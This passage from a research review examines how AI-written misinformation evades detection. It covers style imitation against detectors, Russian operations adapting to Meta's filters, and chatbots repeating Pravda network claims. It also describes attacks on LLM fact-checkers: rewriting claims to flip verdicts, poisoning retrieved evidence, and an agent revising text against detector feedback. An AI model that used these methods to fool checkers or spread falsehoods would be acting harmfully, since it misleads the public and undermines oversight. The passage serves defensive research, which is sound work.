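The disguise also changes the text in ways that matter to a propagandist. The rewriter's average score for preserving meaning was 0.86, compared with 0.93 for ordinary paraphrasing, and nobody checked the facts by hand. In one published example, a coffee maker that "brews delicious coffee quickly" became one whose coffee is ready "in a minute". The rewriter also copied its targets' misspellings and slang, which suit a product review or a comment but would make a false story meant to pass for news less authoritative.

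### Newer models with feedback

The rewriter is based on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. Larger models can come closer to a person's style without special training, but Wang, Tripto and colleagues found in *Catch Me If You Can?* that language models still struggled to imitate everyday authors from a few samples.

Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on personal texts such as condolence letters and wedding vows. Each model saw one text by a person and wrote new ones in the same style. Two texts by the same person had an average similarity of 0.70 on LUAR. A draft by an older model that hadn't seen the person's writing scored 0.50, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.65 and 0.64. People who edited the older model's draft to sound like themselves reached only 0.55.

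Yet a simple classifier using the same LUAR vectors distinguished the imitations from human writing, with an AUROC of 93% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Opus 4.7. Imitations that are close to one person's style on average can apparently still be detected if they all deviate from it in the same direction. Further checks showed that the classifier recognised GPT-5.5 mostly by the length of its texts, which an attacker could easily correct, but recognised Opus 4.7 by its style.

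In a last experiment, an agent based on Opus 4.7 could revise its text 20 times and saw the detector's score after each revision. The detector ended up classifying two of five texts as human, and the other three came much closer to that classification. Five texts are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that an adaptive attacker with a current model can weaken even detection based on a style representation, at least when it works on one text at a time and the detector doesn't change.

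### What carries over to misinformation

A propagandist who keeps revising a story until one detector accepts it may leave other stylistic cues untouched or introduce new ones. Defenders therefore benefit from running several detectors that rely on different kinds of cue, and from keeping some of them out of attackers' reach. Pairing detectors that measure nearly the same thing, such as FastDetectGPT and Binoculars, adds little protection.

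Pooling texts also helps detect misinformation, because a campaign that publishes hundreds of texts exposes more of its habits than a single article does. But the defender has to know which texts belong together. If a campaign spreads 1,000 posts over 200 accounts and imitates a different person on each, a detector that looks at one account at a time has only five posts to work with. Spammers similarly spread their mailings over many infected computers.

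Knowing who wrote a post, or that a machine wrote it, doesn't show whether the post is false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are false, and language models wrote 60% of the false posts and 30% of the rest. A perfect detector of machine text would flag 60 false posts and 2,970 others, so only about 2% of the flagged posts would be false, compared with 1% of all posts.

Pooling cannot close this gap by itself, because it magnifies a difference that already exists in each text. If honest and dishonest writers use the same model in the same way, d in the formula above is zero however many texts the detector combines. Pooled style can link a new account to an operation that investigators have exposed, but style then serves as a source cue. Somebody must first have shown by other means that the operation spreads falsehoods.

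## How do propaganda operations adapt, and does disguise cost them influence?

A laboratory attack succeeds when a detector accepts the text. A propaganda operation also has to reach people, and it can change its websites, accounts or distributors instead of its wording. Investigators have followed four Russian operations closely enough to see what each one changed after it was exposed or removed.

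### Four overlapping operations

| Operation | Method | Exposed in |
|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger | Copies of well-known news sites, promoted through ads and fake accounts | 2022 |
| Storm-1516 | Videos of staged witnesses and forged documents, released through invented outlets and influencers | 2023 |
| CopyCop | Invented news sites filled with articles that language models have rewritten | 2024 |
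| Pravda network | Automatic translation and republication of Russian state media and Telegram posts | 2024 |

Different investigators named these operations, which overlap. John Mark Dougan, a former US marine living in Russia, is behind the CopyCop sites, and *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that he is also considered the architect of Storm-1516. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) attributes a false story on one of Dougan's sites to the Doppelganger team. A tactic that one operation appears to have dropped may therefore have passed to another.

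### What changed on Facebook

The best evidence that an operation altered its text to get past software comes from Doppelganger's ads on Facebook. At first these linked to copies of newspaper sites, at addresses that differed from the real ones by a few characters. EU DisinfoLab (2022), one of the first groups to expose the operation, found that it redirected readers and blocked them according to their location. Meta, which owns Facebook, went on to block more than 6,000 of its domains. The operators' next moves appear in Meta's regular threat reports:

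| Meta's report | What the operators did |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Stopped sharing links and broke up words, as in "U. kr. ai. n. e" |
| August 2024 | Ran ads about food and health that led to articles about the war |
| February 2025 | Posted a few words on an image, without links or politicians' names |
| September 2026 | Paused for over a month, resumed the same tactics and launched smaller separate campaigns |

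The words in some ads were clearly broken up to evade automated detection. *Q1 2024 Adversarial Threat Report*, by Meta's security team (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024), says these ads had an invisible character between every two letters. It describes the resulting text as barely legible, and Facebook users called the ads propaganda in the comments. Meta also updated its detection systems to catch the technique.

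The word "Ukraine" is a content cue because it reveals an ad's subject rather than its tone. The operators were hiding that subject from a filter that seems to have looked for keywords. Their tactic is closer to misspelling "Viagra" in spam than to the restyling that researchers test.

The food and health ads moved the propaganda out of the ad text. *Q2 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Torrey and colleagues, 2024) describes a German ad that offered cheap recipes. People in Germany who clicked on it reached a copy of *Cosmopolitan* with an article blaming the war in Ukraine for food prices, while visitors from other countries saw a page of nonsense. A detector that read only the ad would find no false claim, however well it understood the text.

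By early 2025, the operators had stopped posting links and were posting short slogans on images instead. Meta calls these posts "memes to nowhere" in its *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) and thinks the operators made the change to avoid detection of links and keywords.

The operators' behaviour on other platforms supports the view that Facebook's defences caused these changes. Franklin and colleagues noted in August 2024 that the same operators were still using direct links, normal images and unbroken words elsewhere. If their preferences had changed, the new tactics should have appeared everywhere. *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions* (Nazari, 2024) reports that researchers counted 959 Doppelganger posts on X, formerly Twitter, in about a month.

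Meta says it blocks most of the operation's ads before anyone sees them, though it has an interest in presenting its defences as effective. The news site Nukta reported that the research groups Check First, Reset Tech and AI Forensics found Meta had taken $338,000 for at least 8,000 of these ads between August 2023 and November 2024, or about $42 per ad. Both accounts can be true if the operators submitted many more ads than they managed to run.

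### New addresses for old stories

Most of the other documented changes did not alter the wording. In September 2024, the US Department of Justice seized 32 Doppelganger domains. A month later, the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of an American think tank, found twelve new sites with much the same features and stories (*Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures*, 2024). Ukrainian government analysts counted more than 200 new fake news sites aimed at France in 2025, over 140 of them copies of real outlets, according to Euromaidan Press's *Russia's "Doppelgänger" network floods France with 200 fake news sites* (2025).

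CopyCop also expands by adding sites. The security company Recorded Future (2024) found that CopyCop registered 120 in three days in May 2024 and filled them with articles under more than 1,000 invented bylines. Its methods were broadly the same a year later. The main change was that it had begun to run its own language models, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*. The models were two versions of Llama 3 8B with the safety training removed. Running its own model lets an operation avoid the refusals and account bans of commercial AI companies, but does not make its articles harder to detect.

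Storm-1516 has changed little in three years. The French government agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign interference online, analysed 77 operations that Storm-1516 carried out between August 2023 and March 2025. The European Union sanctioned Dougan and others in 2025. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) shows that X accounts with known links to the operation were still spreading falsehoods in August 2026, this time about the Baltic states, using copied websites and logos of reputable media. The operation also uses influencers, whose followers already trust them.

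The Pravda network has had even less reason to adapt. It runs more than 150 sites in over 80 languages and continued after the EU sanctioned its operator in 2025, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). Similarly, when European internet providers blocked the main address of the Russian state broadcaster RT, its material remained available at another address that RT had registered in March 2022.

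A change is more likely to be an adaptation to a detector if it followed enforcement, affected something that detection software analyzes, and occurred only where that software was in use.

| Change | Followed enforcement | Affects what software reads | Absent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger breaks up words | Yes | Yes, the text | Yes |
| Doppelganger drops links on Facebook | Yes | Yes, the address | Yes |
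| Doppelganger replaces seized domains | Yes | Yes, the address | No comparison |
| CopyCop runs its own models | Unclear | No | No comparison |
| Storm-1516 picks new countries | No clear link | No | No comparison |

The first row is the only one in which operators changed how they wrote. It shows that a filter can force them to disguise their words, but it is little evidence of whether they can disguise their tone. Operators usually had easier options, and a detector that judges sources by their web address gives them a reason to copy a trusted outlet or buy a new domain.

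Propaganda that copies a real outlet benefits from that outlet's reputation. The rating company NewsGuard reported in *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* that Russian impersonation of media brands rose by 850% in a year. But a copied logo also makes a story easy to check, because the real outlet can say that it never published it.

### Propaganda without a false text

Some newer campaigns barely use false articles. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network linked to ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian envoy. The network also ran surveys with leading questions and then advertised the results as statistics. A detector of false news should not flag the Reuters article, because the deception lies in who is paying to promote it and why.

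Meta removes propaganda networks for using false identities, not for what they post. Every network in its 2026 report used generative AI in some form, from profile pictures to automated comments. Meta still concluded that detecting suspicious behaviour works, because it found these networks through signals such as technical traces and links between accounts. That evidence cannot establish how many networks the same signals missed, since a campaign that behaved like ordinary users would not appear in the report.

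### Coded words

Ordinary users also adapt to moderation. They say "unalive" instead of "kill" and "seggs" instead of "sex", a practice known as algospeak. In 2021 NBC News described anti-vaccine Facebook groups that called themselves dance or dinner parties. Members wrote "danced" to mean "got vaccinated", and called Pfizer "pizza" and Moderna "Moana".

Unlike restyling, a code hides the claim from anyone who hasn't learned it. That suits a closed group whose members explain the terms to newcomers, but a campaign that wants to convince strangers has to use words they understand. If a code spreads widely enough to reach strangers, moderators can learn it too.

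Coded words are also a poor sign of falsehood. Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators in 2023 and found that many used algospeak because they believed the platform would otherwise suppress legitimate posts, for example about sexuality. Chinese internet users write "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, to get true accounts of it past censors. A detector that treated such terms as signs of misinformation would penalise people for avoiding an earlier filter.

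Users often don't know which words a platform filters. They copy substitute words from each other and drop them when a post does badly, so a new code word may be a response to a rumour about a detector. Propaganda investigators have the same problem because they usually see a change in behaviour but not the rule that prompted it.

### Does a sober falsehood reach fewer people?

Some researchers hope that style cues will last because falsehoods spread less well without them. Horne and colleagues expected producers of unreliable news to keep using simple, negative language because such language spreads. On this view, a propagandist who writes like a news agency will evade detection at the expense of losing readers.

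The best-known study of how true and false stories spread, published in 2018 by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, covered about 126,000 stories that fact-checkers had rated and some three million people had shared on Twitter. False stories were 70% more likely to be shared than true ones. They also differed more from what users had recently seen, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust.

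The study measured those emotions in the replies, so it doesn't show that the false stories used emotional language. "The town's water contains a nerve agent" is plainly worded but would alarm anyone who lives there. A restyled claim is just as novel and keeps much of its power to shock.

Other researchers have studied the wording of posts directly. In 2017 William Brady and colleagues analysed more than 560,000 Twitter posts on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "shame", was associated with about 20% more sharing. In 2021 Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn found that this result did not hold consistently in other collections of posts. They also showed that the same method could make the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appear in a post look like a cause of sharing.

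Randomised trials avoid that problem. The website Upworthy used to show different visitors different headlines for the same story, and Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 of these headlines in 2023. Each additional negative word raised the click rate of an average-length headline by 2.3%, so a headline that would have attracted 1,000 clicks would attract 1,023.

The two estimates imply very different costs. Suppose a propagandist removes three emotional words from a story:

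| Estimate used | Gain per word | Loss from removing three words |
|---|---|---|
| Upworthy headlines, clicks | 2.3% | 7% |
| Twitter posts, sharing | 20% | 42% |

The Upworthy estimate is more reliable evidence of cause and effect, but it covers only clicks on headlines from one mostly upbeat site. Neither study tested falsehoods specifically.

A small loss can grow if a story depends on readers passing it on. Suppose that each post leads to r further posts on average, where r is below 1. The total number of posts for each original one is then

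1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If sober wording lowers r by 7%, the effect depends on how the story spreads:

| How 100 original posts spread | r, emotional | Total posts | r, sober | Total posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from reader to reader | 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.84 | about 610 |
| Mostly through paid accounts | 0.20 | 125 | 0.19 | about 123 |

Disguise would reduce the first story's reach by almost 40% and the second's by less than 2%. An advertising-funded site that relies on readers to share its stories therefore has good reason to keep its emotional style, while a state-funded operation that pays influencers has much less reason to do so.

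The operations' results also suggest that distribution matters more than tone. Recorded Future found that CopyCop's machine-written articles received little or no amplification on social media in early 2024. But according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), Storm-1516's stories have reached millions of views in several countries, and Western politicians have sometimes repeated them. This isn't a controlled comparison, since Storm-1516 puts more work into each story and investigators are more likely to notice the stories that succeed.

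One of its best-known stories shows how other people can make propaganda more emotional. In late 2023 the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* and Dougan's site DC Weekly claimed that people close to Ukraine's president had bought yachts, citing supposed documents from a yacht brokers' association. About two weeks later, as Lyndell recounts, JD Vance, then a US senator, asked on a podcast whether Americans should have their Social Security cut so that a Ukrainian minister could buy a bigger yacht. Vance added a threat to American grandparents to a story that had relied on a shocking claim and apparent evidence.

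Hacked files described by Lyndell show that operators collected such reposts, along with articles debunking the story, in a folder meant for Russia's Presidential Administration. If the client counts a debunking as a success, an operator has little reason to disguise the work carefully. Lyndell still concludes that the team has had more failures than successes.

### Does it persuade fewer people?

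Sober or machine-written text is better at convincing readers than at attracting them. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Russia or Iran. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund a wall on the US border with Mexico. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote new articles making the same central claims as the six, using other propaganda articles as examples. More than 8,000 American adults took part in the study.

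| What participants read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the subject | 24.4% |
| Article by GPT-3 | 43.5% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |

GPT-3's articles had 83% of the original propaganda's effect on readers' agreement, even though nobody had selected the best ones. When people improved the instructions or discarded weak articles, GPT-3's articles were as persuasive as the originals under some conditions. The experiment measured agreement immediately after reading, without a platform label or an opposing view, so the lasting effect would probably be smaller.

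In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues examined DC Weekly, the site that carried the yacht story, before and after it began using GPT-3 to rewrite other outlets' articles in September 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment with several hundred Americans, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Machine writing thus increased output without an obvious loss of persuasiveness, although the articles' subjects also changed.

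Neither experiment isolates the effect of tone, since GPT-3 can imitate both angry propaganda and a news agency. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study, comes closer. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They gave the models different strategies and measured how far participants' opinions moved.

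The most effective strategy was to provide as many facts and as much evidence as possible, which persuaded people 27% more than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals tailored to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across the experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 percentage points.

The persuasive claims were often wrong. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A text full of figures and references can persuade people even when many of the figures are false. Such a text also lacks the style cues that Horne and Adalı found in the fake news of 2016, which had fewer quotations and more capitals than real news. A propagandist who filled a text with figures and references to fool a detector might also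 make it more persuasive.

But the participants had agreed to talk with a model, whereas someone scrolling through a news feed can skip a dense paragraph. They were also discussing political opinions, which are not simply true or false. Researchers could test the question directly by showing people emotional and sober versions of the same false claim, measuring clicks, sharing and belief, and running both versions through a detector. Until someone does, the most likely answer is that disguised propaganda gets somewhat less attention but is believed almost as much.

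### When the reader is a machine

A falsehood aimed at a language model doesn't need to interest a human reader first. Developers train models on text that programs collect from the web, and those programs can collect a page whether or not its headline is shocking. Many chatbots also search the web for pages that match the question before they answer, so a dull article on the right subject may be the best match.

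The chatbot then puts the claim in its own words. A user who asks about a rumour may receive a calm summary with a link and never see the site's name, layout or errors. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as an attack on the evidence environment rather than on the wording of a claim.

The Pravda network looks suited to such a strategy. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year, on sites that were hard for people to navigate. NewsGuard found that some of the sites had only about a thousand visitors a month. A plausible reason for publishing so much to so few people is that the articles are meant for machines, although the operator may also be paid according to how much it publishes.

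The evidence of intent is more direct for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, one of the companies behind Doppelganger. It planned to use fake sites and copies of Wikipedia to influence AI systems and search engines, according to internal documents obtained by Bloomberg and reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites to influence AI and users* (2026). What the agency achieved may differ from what it planned.

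### How often chatbots repeat the claims

Researchers have measured how often chatbots repeat false claims when asked about them. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 falsehoods that the Pravda network had published. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and found that they repeated false claims much less often.

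| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Linked to or cited the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ far more in how often chatbots repeated the network's claims than in how often they cited it. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots usually described the sites as unverified or disputed when they cited them. Question wording may explain much of the remaining difference. NewsGuard tests each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it, so its average is a poor estimate of what a neutral user would see.

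NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news, which come from many sources besides Russia. The ten chatbots repeated 18% of these claims in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Most of them had gained access to web search, which let them answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages. In 2025, the share of false claims repeated ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection.

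### Seeding or a shortage of good sources

NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project think the Pravda network seeds the web with falsehoods so that chatbots will absorb them, a practice known as "LLM grooming". When Alyukov and colleagues audited chatbots, the chatbots cited the network mostly in answer to narrow questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers think a shortage of good sources, or "data void", explains this better than grooming does.

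The explanations lead to different remedies. If millions of articles are changing what models learn in training, developers have to remove those articles from their training data. If a chatbot cites the network only because its search found nothing better, a reliable article on the subject may be enough. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by asking the same questions with web search switched off. A model that still repeated the claim must have learned it in training, unless the question itself gave the claim away. They could also repeat the questions after a fact-check appears.

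The two can also work together, because a seeded article has most influence where there is little else to find. An operation can create such a gap by inventing an event. In February 2026, twenty Pravda sites reported that Ukraine's president had told Belgium's prime minister in a phone call that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". DFRLab traced the story to the website of a Belgian entertainment radio station and found no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet that had reported the call. The articles were short and contained little information about their sources.

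Reporters seldom write about a phone call that did not take place, so a search for it would at first have returned mainly the false version. A denial or fact-check can add an accurate account, but somebody has to notice the story first. An operation that publishes thousands of stories a day can succeed even if most of them are quickly rebutted. The rest need no emotional language, because for a short time they are the only articles on the subject.

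## Does checking claims against evidence end the race?

A checker that compares a story with the public record should be harder to fool than one that reads only the story, because rewriting a false story doesn't change the record. But an attacker may still be able to fool it by making it search for the wrong thing or by planting false evidence where it will look.

### From headline to verdict

In the simplest design, which *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes, one component retrieves documents and another decides whether they support the claim, refute it or contain too little information. Newer systems leave more of the planning to language models. Given the headline about tap water, such a system would go through five steps:

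1. It extracts statements that it can check, such as "tap water causes memory loss" and "officials have admitted this".
2. It writes search queries for each statement and retrieves pages.
3. It ranks the pages by how well they match the query and, in more careful systems, by how reliable, recent and independent they are.
4. It compares each statement with the best pages.
5. It combines the results into a verdict and writes a justification.

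Splitting a claim into parts can expose a falsehood that a single search would miss. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A checker that also searches for where the story first appeared will find that it came from a satirical website.

If claim extraction works, it removes the capitals and the word "shocking" before the search begins, so a sober version of the headline leads to the same evidence. But extraction can miss what a headline implies. From "officials acknowledge concerns about tap water and memory loss", a checker might extract only the claim that officials have concerns. That claim could be true, while readers still conclude that the water is dangerous.

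A claim's wording also affects the search for evidence. Informal posts share fewer words with the documents that could refute them, and a post like "he finally admitted it" doesn't name the person or the subject. A checker can fill in the missing names, but *BiCon-Gate* (2026) warns that a wrong guess changes the claim being checked. *SUCEA* (2025) proposes searching twice, using the first results to reword each part of the claim before the second search.

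Finally, a language model has to compare the claim with the evidence, and hedging or a confident tone may affect its judgment, as it does with other models.

### Rewriting claims to mislead the checker

*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an attacker can exploit these weaknesses. GPT-4o rewrote 500 PolitiFact-rated political statements up to ten times each. The attacker received only the checker's verdict of true or false. After each failure, a second copy of GPT-4o revised the instructions based on the earlier attempts.

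The table shows the share of correct verdicts that each method reversed. The last column shows how often CAMOUFLAGE still succeeded when a language model simplified the rewritten claims before the check.

| Checker | Accuracy on original claims | Best attack on words or letters | CAMOUFLAGE | CAMOUFLAGE, claims simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86% | 1% | 20% | 10% |
| ICL | 71% | 4% | 30% | 11% |
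| Verifact | 82% | 2% | 40% | 21% |
| ClaimBuster | 61% | 27% | 97% | 58% |

CAMOUFLAGE averages 47%, but the results for ClaimBuster inflate that figure. This older system often answered that it had too little information, and the researchers counted that as an error, though a platform would not necessarily treat such an answer as approval. The average for the other three systems is 30%. The attacks on words and letters were also at a disadvantage, because they chose their edits using a stand-in model instead of the checker's own verdicts.

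A rewrite counted only if it passed two automatic similarity tests and a language model judged that it was readable and kept the main assertion. To set the thresholds, the researchers had three graduate students rate 200 other rewrites, then chose values that would exclude every rewrite the students had rejected. The students agreed well, though not perfectly, about meaning.

Even so, some of the successful rewrites may have weakened the claim, since they used words like "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* has its annotators test for this by considering whether any possible evidence would support one version but not the other. An inconclusive study could support "tap water might cause memory loss" but not "tap water causes memory loss", so a checker could reasonably give the two claims different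 verdicts.

The rewrites were also 28–54% longer than the originals and harder to read, at about college level instead of eighth grade, which could reduce a false story's audience. This difference also suggested a defence. Simplifying claims before checking them cut the attack's success by 40–65%. However, Bethany and colleagues tested this only on rewrites made without the defence in place, so an attacker who adapts to it might do better.

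An attacker may not need to see the target's verdicts. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed rewrites of claims against a separate search model, then tried them on three other checkers. Some rewrites made the key terms less prominent in the search, while others complicated the reasoning or referred to people and events indirectly. On 1,642 claims, about half of them true, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for DEFAME, from 78% to 62% for HiSS and from 66% to 51% for LEMMA.

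Ou and colleagues also measured how much having to preserve a claim's meaning limits an attacker. When their program didn't check the meaning as it worked, it reversed 43% of the practice model's verdicts, but only 23% of the attempts both reversed the verdict and still made the same claim. With the check, 37% did both.

### Planting false evidence

He and colleagues attacked DEFAME and another checker, InFact, by adding false items to the evidence they search. Each claim had an average of about 820 genuine items. The attacker guessed which sub-questions the checker would ask and wrote false evidence for each, so that the answers would be consistent. The table covers only claims that the checkers had judged correctly before the attack.

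| False items added | DEFAME, verdicts inverted | InFact, verdicts inverted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the genuine items (about 8) | 42% | 46% |
| 8% of the genuine items (about 66) | 64% | 60% |

Only eight of the hundreds of items available to the fact-checker DEFAME were false, but they made up 65% of what it retrieved. The attacker had written them to match likely searches, and DEFAME reads only the best matches.

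The checkers' written justifications also helped the attacker, because they revealed which evidence had decided the verdict. When the attacker used them to choose where to concentrate the false items, the success rate rose by as much as 12 percentage points. Hiding the justifications would make attacks harder, but readers would have less reason to trust the verdicts. Filtering out groups of suspiciously similar items worked better, lowering the attack's success rate to about 26% for both checkers.

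These tests used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, but newer models have the same problem. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave two models three documents for each of 638 claims and replaced some of the documents with altered copies. The copies kept the original source's style but changed a decisive fact, much like the output of RADAR's generator. The models had to choose among six labels, from true to false, including one for uncertain claims.

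| Altered documents | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy | GPT-5.4, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 50% |
| One of three | 39% | 39% |
| Two of three | 30% | 33% |
| All three | 9% | 18% |

One altered document did considerable harm even though two genuine ones remained. More elaborate procedures were not reliably safer. With GPT-5.4, the accuracy of a procedure that builds arguments for and against each claim fell from 52% to 9% after one document was altered. Many of its errors were near misses, however, such as "mostly false" instead of "false".

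Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, show how much the order of search results matters. They built four small artificial internets with thousands of articles about invented events and put one false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18%, even though it could keep searching and several other articles contained the true facts. It barely searched more, averaging 6.6 searches instead of 6.5. In a small comparison group, people's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%, so the evidence was enough for a reader who compared sources.

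False evidence can also look like independent confirmation. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten models on shopping questions after adding pages that promoted invented brands. The table shows how often three of the models recommended a brand after seeing it on a planted page. The second row for each model shows the rate when its instructions included a warning about manipulated evidence.

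| Model | Instructions | Bare assertion | Natural-looking guide or review | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Ordinary | 30% | 39% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cautious | 17% | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 33% | 48% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cautious | 33% | 49% | 43% |
| Kimi K3 | Ordinary | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | Cautious | 11% | 24% | 19% |

Across all ten models, caution raised the share of cases in which the model obtained independent evidence about the brand from about 2% to 17%, but it also increased the use of tokens, the units of text that models process, by 24.5%. Shopping questions differ from news, where a model is more likely to have background knowledge. Fake reviews have also misled chatbots outside the laboratory. In March 2026, television investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it online,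 and several chatbots then recommended it.

### Which attack costs more?

Planting evidence is harder than rewriting a claim, which takes a language model and a few attempts. The attacker needs pages that a search engine will find and rank highly and that a checker will trust, and each new claim needs new pages. Ou and colleagues consider control over the evidence unrealistic for most attackers. The success rates that He and colleagues report apply only once the pages are in place, because the team inserted its items directly.

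In the earlier cost model, an attacker gained 1 from getting a story through and paid 5 to remove a contradiction with the evidence. The cost of 5 was based on a checker that always notices the contradiction. If rewriting costs 0.1 and fools the checker 30% of the time, the attacker makes an average profit of 0.2. Planted evidence that works 45% of the time is profitable only if it costs less than 0.45.

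The defender can influence how hard it is to plant false evidence by choosing which sources the checker accepts. If the checker accepts any website, the attacker needs only a cheap domain, and the Pravda network already publishes on a large scale. If it accepts only court records, official statistics and established newspapers, the attacker has to compromise or deceive one of those sources. But a checker this strict will find nothing about many local or recent events.

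Planting evidence may be worth the effort because one planted page can support every version of a claim, while a rewrite disguises only one text. The page may also mislead journalists and readers. But it leaves public traces, such as domains and publication dates, that investigators can follow.

### When the evidence cannot settle the question

A checker's accuracy on old claims can be a poor predictor of its accuracy on breaking news. The model that Ou and colleagues practised on judged 90.5% of the original claims correctly, partly because it could often find a published fact-check of the same claim. No such fact-check exists in the first hours of a story, so the correct verdict then is that there is too little evidence, whether the story is true or false. A platform still has to decide whether to show the story in the meantime, and it should run the check again as reports appear.

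Other claims have no simple verdict. Wang and colleagues give the example of a claim that Tim Cook will step down as head of Apple and then take over OpenAI. The first half could be true and the second false, so a checker should report on each separately. Even with genuine evidence, the best combination of model and method chose the correct label out of six for only 54% of claims, though most errors were close to the correct label. The best result for the separate parts of claims was 78%.

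Accurate evidence can also mislead a model. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave search agents accurate documents that answered a slightly different question. For example, an agent asked for the official winner of an Oscar might find a page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. Across 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points and a maximum of 17.3. When one model was told to check exactly what each document supported, the share of answers it copied from the wrong question fell from 21% to 14%.

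A propagandist can exploit the same weakness to mislead human readers. Suppose an article reports that three people in a town developed dementia after drinking the tap water. The report may be true, but so many people drink tap water that some will develop dementia anyway. A checker that tests each sentence separately will approve the article. To detect the problem, it has to infer what readers will conclude and check whether the article compares the town with others.

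Researchers can measure some of this slant. *JANUS* (2026) compares each sentence with a neutral statement of the same fact and scores whether the wording amplifies good news or softens bad news. Because it scores only what is written, it misses facts the writer left out. The method also makes the verdict depend on wording again, which evidence checking was meant to avoid.

### Signals outside the text

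When the evidence is missing or disputed, a platform can still examine who published a story and how it spread.

| Signal | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | How an attacker can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source history | How accurate an outlet's earlier stories were | Whether this story is true | Copy or buy a trusted outlet |
| Coordinated accounts | That one operator probably controls many accounts | Whether their posts are false | Vary the accounts' behaviour or pay real influencers |
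| Signed provenance | Who signed a file and whether anyone has altered it since | Whether the signer told the truth | Publish without a signature |

A source's track record helps in deciding how much scrutiny its stories need, much as a sender's reputation does for email. It helps most when that record is very good or very bad. Shah and Ozgur left sites of middling reliability out of their artificial internets because models in early trials had trouble telling them apart from reliable and unreliable ones.

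Coordination is weak evidence that a claim is false, because hidden networks also promote accurate articles, as the one linked to ANO Dialog did, and volunteers may openly coordinate a truthful campaign. Loth, Kappes and Pahl nevertheless argue in *Industrialized Deception* (2026) that defenders will have to rely more on behaviour, because generators can adjust text to evade any fixed classifier. But attackers can manipulate behaviour too. Wei and colleagues review attacks that mislead detectors with invented commenters, artificial sharing and altered account profiles. One attack instead selects real comments that make a false story look credible.

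Signed provenance means attaching a cryptographic record of a file's origin. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to Loth and colleagues, its December 2025 version extended these records to live video and plain text, and Google has built the standard into its Pixel cameras.

A digital signature could expose a copied newspaper site, because the copy would lack it. This helps only if the newspaper signs everything and readers or platforms check. A missing signature means little while most honest content is unsigned. Even a valid signature proves only where content came from, so a propaganda outlet can sign its own false stories. Signed records may also contain a location or a name, which could endanger activists and whistleblowers.

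A truthful label that reveals how a text was produced could also discredit an accurate article. A study cited by Loth and colleagues found that people generally trust a text less when they learn that AI wrote it.

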